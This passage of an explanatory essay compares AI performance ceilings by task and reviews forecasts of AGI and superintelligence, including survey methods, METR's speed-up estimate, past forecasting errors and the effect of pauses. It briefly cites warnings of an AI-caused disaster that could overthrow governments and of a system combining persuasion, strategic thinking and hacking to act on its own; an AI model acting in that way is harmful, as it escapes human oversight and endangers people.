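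It would be a strange coincidence if evolution, which had to fit the brain through a birth canal and run it on about 20 watts, had produced the best possible mind. This is a good argument against a universal limit at human level. But the main examples given are chess, Go, shogi, protein structures and a television quiz, all tasks with plenty of room to exceed human performance. They can't show that every task has such room, and draughts is a counterexample.

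So Shah and colleagues could be right about machines in general while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about certain tasks. They would still disagree about how many tasks leave little room above human performance. AGI Friday agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but argues that they are wrong about the general pattern, and that most fields are more like chess and mathematics.

### Which valuable tasks have high ceilings

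Room above human level is likely where the result depends mostly on good choices, there are too many options for a person to consider, and gains can build on one another. These are rough judgements for some important tasks:

| Task | What sets the ceiling | Room above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Logic and the length of proofs | Enormous |
| Writing faster software, designing chips | Physics and hard computation | Probably large |
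| Designing drugs and materials | What chemistry and biology allow | Probably large, but slow to reach |
| Persuasion | How far listeners are willing to move | Some, at least in text |
| Forecasting elections and wars | Chance and hidden information | Disputed |
| Daily weather months ahead | Growth of measurement errors | Almost none |

The case for a very high ceiling is strongest in mathematics, because some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read in a lifetime. But many of those theorems may interest no one, so the room above human performance in valuable mathematics is less certain.

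A small lead over human experts can be valuable when it applies to many decisions. Suppose an AI wins 52% of its bets at even odds. This lead would be hard to notice over an evening, but after 10,000 bets of $1,000 each, the AI can expect a profit of $400,000, and its chance of having lost money is about 1 in 30,000. Governments and companies also make thousands of similar decisions, so a slightly better system could end up far ahead even in fields where nobody can be much better than an expert.

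## Forecasts of when superintelligence could arrive

Forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI range from 2027 to 2098. They differ partly because forecasters are answering different questions, some about AI research alone and others about every human job. But definitions can't fully explain the range, because some of the earliest dates come from people who use the most demanding definitions.

### What each forecast asks for

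The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company has when it would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This takes great depth in a single field. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much.

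TED-AI would count as superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition, but might not under the AI Futures Project's own definition, which requires a large lead over the best humans.

In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the magazine Exame. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because a system could do that without being better than the people who do such projects now.

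The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AGI. In the easier one, on "weakly general AI", forecasters predict when a single system will pass a text-based Turing test, solve common-sense language puzzles, do well at school mathematics and learn an old video game. The harder one adds a longer and more adversarial Turing test, programming problems and the assembly of a model car. In Metaculus's July 2026 question list, the forecasters' dates were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The physical task probably accounts for some of the difference.

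The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a much more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' median probability that it arrives before 2100 is 80%. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

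AI Impacts surveys researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a 50% chance of such AI by 2042.

Two other forecasts from the autumn of 2026 concern superintelligence itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI and superintelligence separately. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV conference that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away.

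| Forecast | Breadth required | Depth required | Date or probability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Four kinds of test | Roughly a capable person | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Conversation, exams, coding and a physical task | Roughly a capable person | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Above the 90th-percentile professional | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
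| AI Impacts survey, high-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better and cheaper than people | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey, full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than people | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| Cybernews survey, AGI | A wide range of intellectual tasks | A well-trained person | 22% say it exists; 44% expect it within five years | October 2026 |
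| Hinton, Bengio and others | Research projects | Work that takes a person months | Possibly mid-2028 | September 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, SAR | AI research | Replaces the best human researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | Virtually all tasks | Above top experts | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Cybernews survey, superintelligence | A wide range of intellectual fields | Considerably above the best experts | 6% say it exists; 21% expect it in six to ten years | October 2026 |
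| Turner, superintelligence | A broad range of tasks | Above humans | 12 to 18 months | Autumn 2026 |

Only the last three rows describe systems that are both broad and better than the best people. Of those three, only the Cybernews definition requires a considerable lead.

### Why the dates differ by decades

Lifland and colleagues expect SAR before TED-AI because of how the two are defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts disagree with them about how fast AI will improve. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts have a median of 2050 for AGI, even though TED-AI requires more depth than the institute's AGI and at least as much breadth.

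Forecasts can also depend more on a question's wording than on its meaning. AI Impacts counts labour as fully automated when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation consists of tasks, this should happen no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the survey's 50% date for full automation is 2098, 56 years after its date for high-level machine intelligence (2042). In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart (2047 and 2116), and in 2022, 105 years apart (2059 and 2164). The answers are becoming more consistent, but it is hard to know which date to believe.

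The method of combining survey answers also affects the forecast. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers are certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively. The median of their dates is 2040, but the mean is 2057.

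The people who answer surveys may not be typical of the field. In 2023, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 10% replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. But the leading AI companies now publish less in these venues, so the survey probably includes too few of their staff, who may well expect faster progress. These biases would shift the forecasts in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

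The answers were also almost two years old when AI Impacts published them. The survey's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Given what has happened since December 2024, a survey taken now would probably produce an even earlier date.

### The interval between AGI and superintelligence

AI Impacts has also asked researchers how likely machines would be to become vastly better than humans at all professions once high-level machine intelligence exists. In its 2022 survey, the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Combined with the newer estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, this implies at least a 30% chance of vastly superhuman machines by 2072 ($0.5 \times 0.6$), if the interval doesn't depend on the starting date. This figure is rough because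 different people answered the two surveys.

The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval. If SAR arrives during 2027 and TED-AI has about even odds of arriving before 2028, the gap between them may be only months. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in around a year, but it assumes a software-only singularity, meaning progress that keeps accelerating without more chips.

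Genewein and colleagues don't estimate the interval. They think current methods could run into their natural limits by the end of the decade, or progress could keep accelerating well past human level. They warn that a median date may be of little use for making decisions, because if growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the estimated rate lead to enormous errors in the forecast.

In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists and 5.9% said superintelligence does, so at least 16% think AGI has arrived but superintelligence has not.

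The time between AGI and superintelligence depends heavily on how uneven AI's abilities are when it reaches AGI. A system already far better than people at most tasks would still need to raise its weakest abilities from human level to far above it. Machines took three years to go from beginner to expert level in image recognition and almost 50 in chess, so progress on single tasks is consistent with either a short interval or a long one.

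### What changed minds in late 2026

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, both expected SAR in 2027, and the biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic.

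If Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times its earlier pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, AI alone raised the pace to

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times what it would have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues then made new forecasts in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gives SAR in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research that Claude does at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The earliest forecast, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate.

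Filtering the model this way treats METR's estimate as correct, which is questionable when the estimate is so surprising. Suppose such fast progress had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR's method reports it 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. After a positive report, the chance would be

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.2} \approx 14\%$$

These error rates are invented, and Lifland and colleagues have good reason to think their old model was too slow. But the real uncertainty is large. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, and the same 80% share, AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.3.

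Other people made similar statements at about the same time, but they weren't all predicting the same thing. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as Mother Jones reports. She was describing what an extrapolation gives if nothing interrupts it. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He was forecasting harm, which an AI might cause without being better than people at nearly everything.

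Hinton had expected machines much smarter than people in about ten years. According to Albeu's *Geoffrey Hinton paralajmëron*, he changed his mind after hearing in Christiano's lectures that it could happen within 18 months. Reacting to the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he warned of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a far higher bar than TED-AI. He gave no date for it but said that what people do over the next year will matter greatly.

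Turner reasoned more from particular skills. He thinks AI is already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways but still lacks common sense in places. He considers the important question to be whether a system can combine abilities such as persuasion, strategic thinking and hacking well enough to act on its own. He expects AI's strategic thinking to improve as people give it jobs like running a company.

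These forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they are not independent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and several others changed their forecasts largely because of one METR report, and Hinton changed his because of Christiano. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects faster progress but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months.

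### The case for later dates

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun argue that current methods lack something essential. In September 2026 Marcus still disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión. LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% were sure that current methods are enough. If a breakthrough is necessary, extending present trends can't predict when it will happen. It could take decades, or someone could find it next year with the help of AI.

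Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. He has argued that much of the recent progress came from letting models use more computing power on each task, which becomes very expensive. Genewein and colleagues put recent growth in effective compute at 11.25-fold a year, which would fall to 4.5-fold if spending stopped growing now. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would take about 2.9 years at the first rate and about 4.6 years at the second. Such a slowdown would make the 2027 forecasts wrong but would still allow superintelligence well before 2050, unless returns to computing power also fell.

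Naam's argument from real work could support a much longer delay. Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of research tasks AI can do inside companies by a factor of more than 100. A factor of 100 is about seven doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the scenario is a little over two years too early. But the horizon at 80% reliability on OpenAI's research tasks rose only from about 13 to 17 minutes between March and October 2026, a doubling time of about 18 months. Seven doublings at that pace would take more than ten years.

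Estimates at lower reliability are less favourable to Naam. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on ordinary tasks at AI companies is a half or a third of METR's figure, and finds no sign that this gap is growing quickly. Naam's measure better indicates when people can stop checking AI's work, but failed attempts are often acceptable in research, so success half the time may be enough to speed it up a lot.

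### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most early forecasts on record were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but that didn't happen until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, lists these and many others, but a list of failures can't show how often forecasters were right.

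In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but the models of that year could not store new long-term memories. In early 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by the end of 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research called that unlikely and wished Anthropic had made more precise predictions, including some for the years in between.

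More recently, most forecasters have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened:

- In December 2024, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI had helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026.
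- Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters did. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They were at $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet, and they were right.

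Even experts made large errors in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would do so by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

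Todd attributes his own mistakes to assuming that the faster progress after 2024 would partly fade, which it didn't, and to thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny that way, but if progress multiplies low scores by a constant factor, the same amount of progress again would raise the score to 8%.

Company leaders' forecasts were better than most. Todd thinks someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well. *AI 2027* also did well on many measures. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's revenue forecast for the leading company was too low, at $38 billion for September 2026 compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic.

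The scenario was much less accurate about AI's contribution to research. Second Thoughts discussed an earlier assessment that put the speed-up from AI at 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues placed the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers very quickly, or nobody can measure its usefulness well enough to tell whether it is ahead of or behind the scenario.

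Recent forecasters underestimated AI's depth on tasks with easily checked answers, but they were about right that AI wouldn't transform the whole economy by now. Simon, Good and Musk were wrong about breadth. A forecast of superintelligence has to be right about both, so the missed mathematics forecasts are a reason to forecast an earlier date, but the change should be smaller than if superintelligence depended on mathematics alone.

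### Pauses and regulation

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and AI Impacts has asked researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. Metaculus's questions have no such condition, so its forecasters should allow for pauses, new laws and wars. The difference can be large. If $A$ is the arrival of SAR in 2027,

$$P(A) = P(A \mid \text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{no slowdown}) + P(A \mid \text{slowdown})\,P(\text{slowdown})$$

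Suppose a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is then $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 45\%$. The forecaster could truthfully call SAR in 2027 likely without a slowdown but unlikely overall.

How much a pause delays superintelligence depends on what it stops. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Even if that had stopped all of the company's progress, the delay would have been two weeks. A year at half speed would cause a six-month delay. Withholding a finished model from the public may cause no delay, because the company can still use the model for research. For the same reason, a law that only requires safety tests before release may not cause any either, while a limit on training or internal use could delay more capable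 systems.

A pause by one company also delays SAR less if its rivals continue. If the leading company is 12 months from SAR and the next is 15 months away, a six-month pause by the leader alone delays SAR by only three months, because the rival gets there first. Delays much longer than the leader's lead require several companies or governments to act together. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they expect China could steal the method for training SAR.

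Some AI companies have begun to support limits, at least in public. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes an essay by Amodei on what legislation to pace AI development should contain, and an OpenAI proposal to use its perplexity measure for the same purpose. Neither has yet slowed development by a known amount.

Slowdowns will also make the forecasts harder to judge. If governments restrict AI training in early 2027 and SAR doesn't arrive that year, Lifland and colleagues' prediction will not have failed, because it was conditional on there being no such slowdown. If their warning helps bring about the restrictions, nobody will find out whether the date was right.
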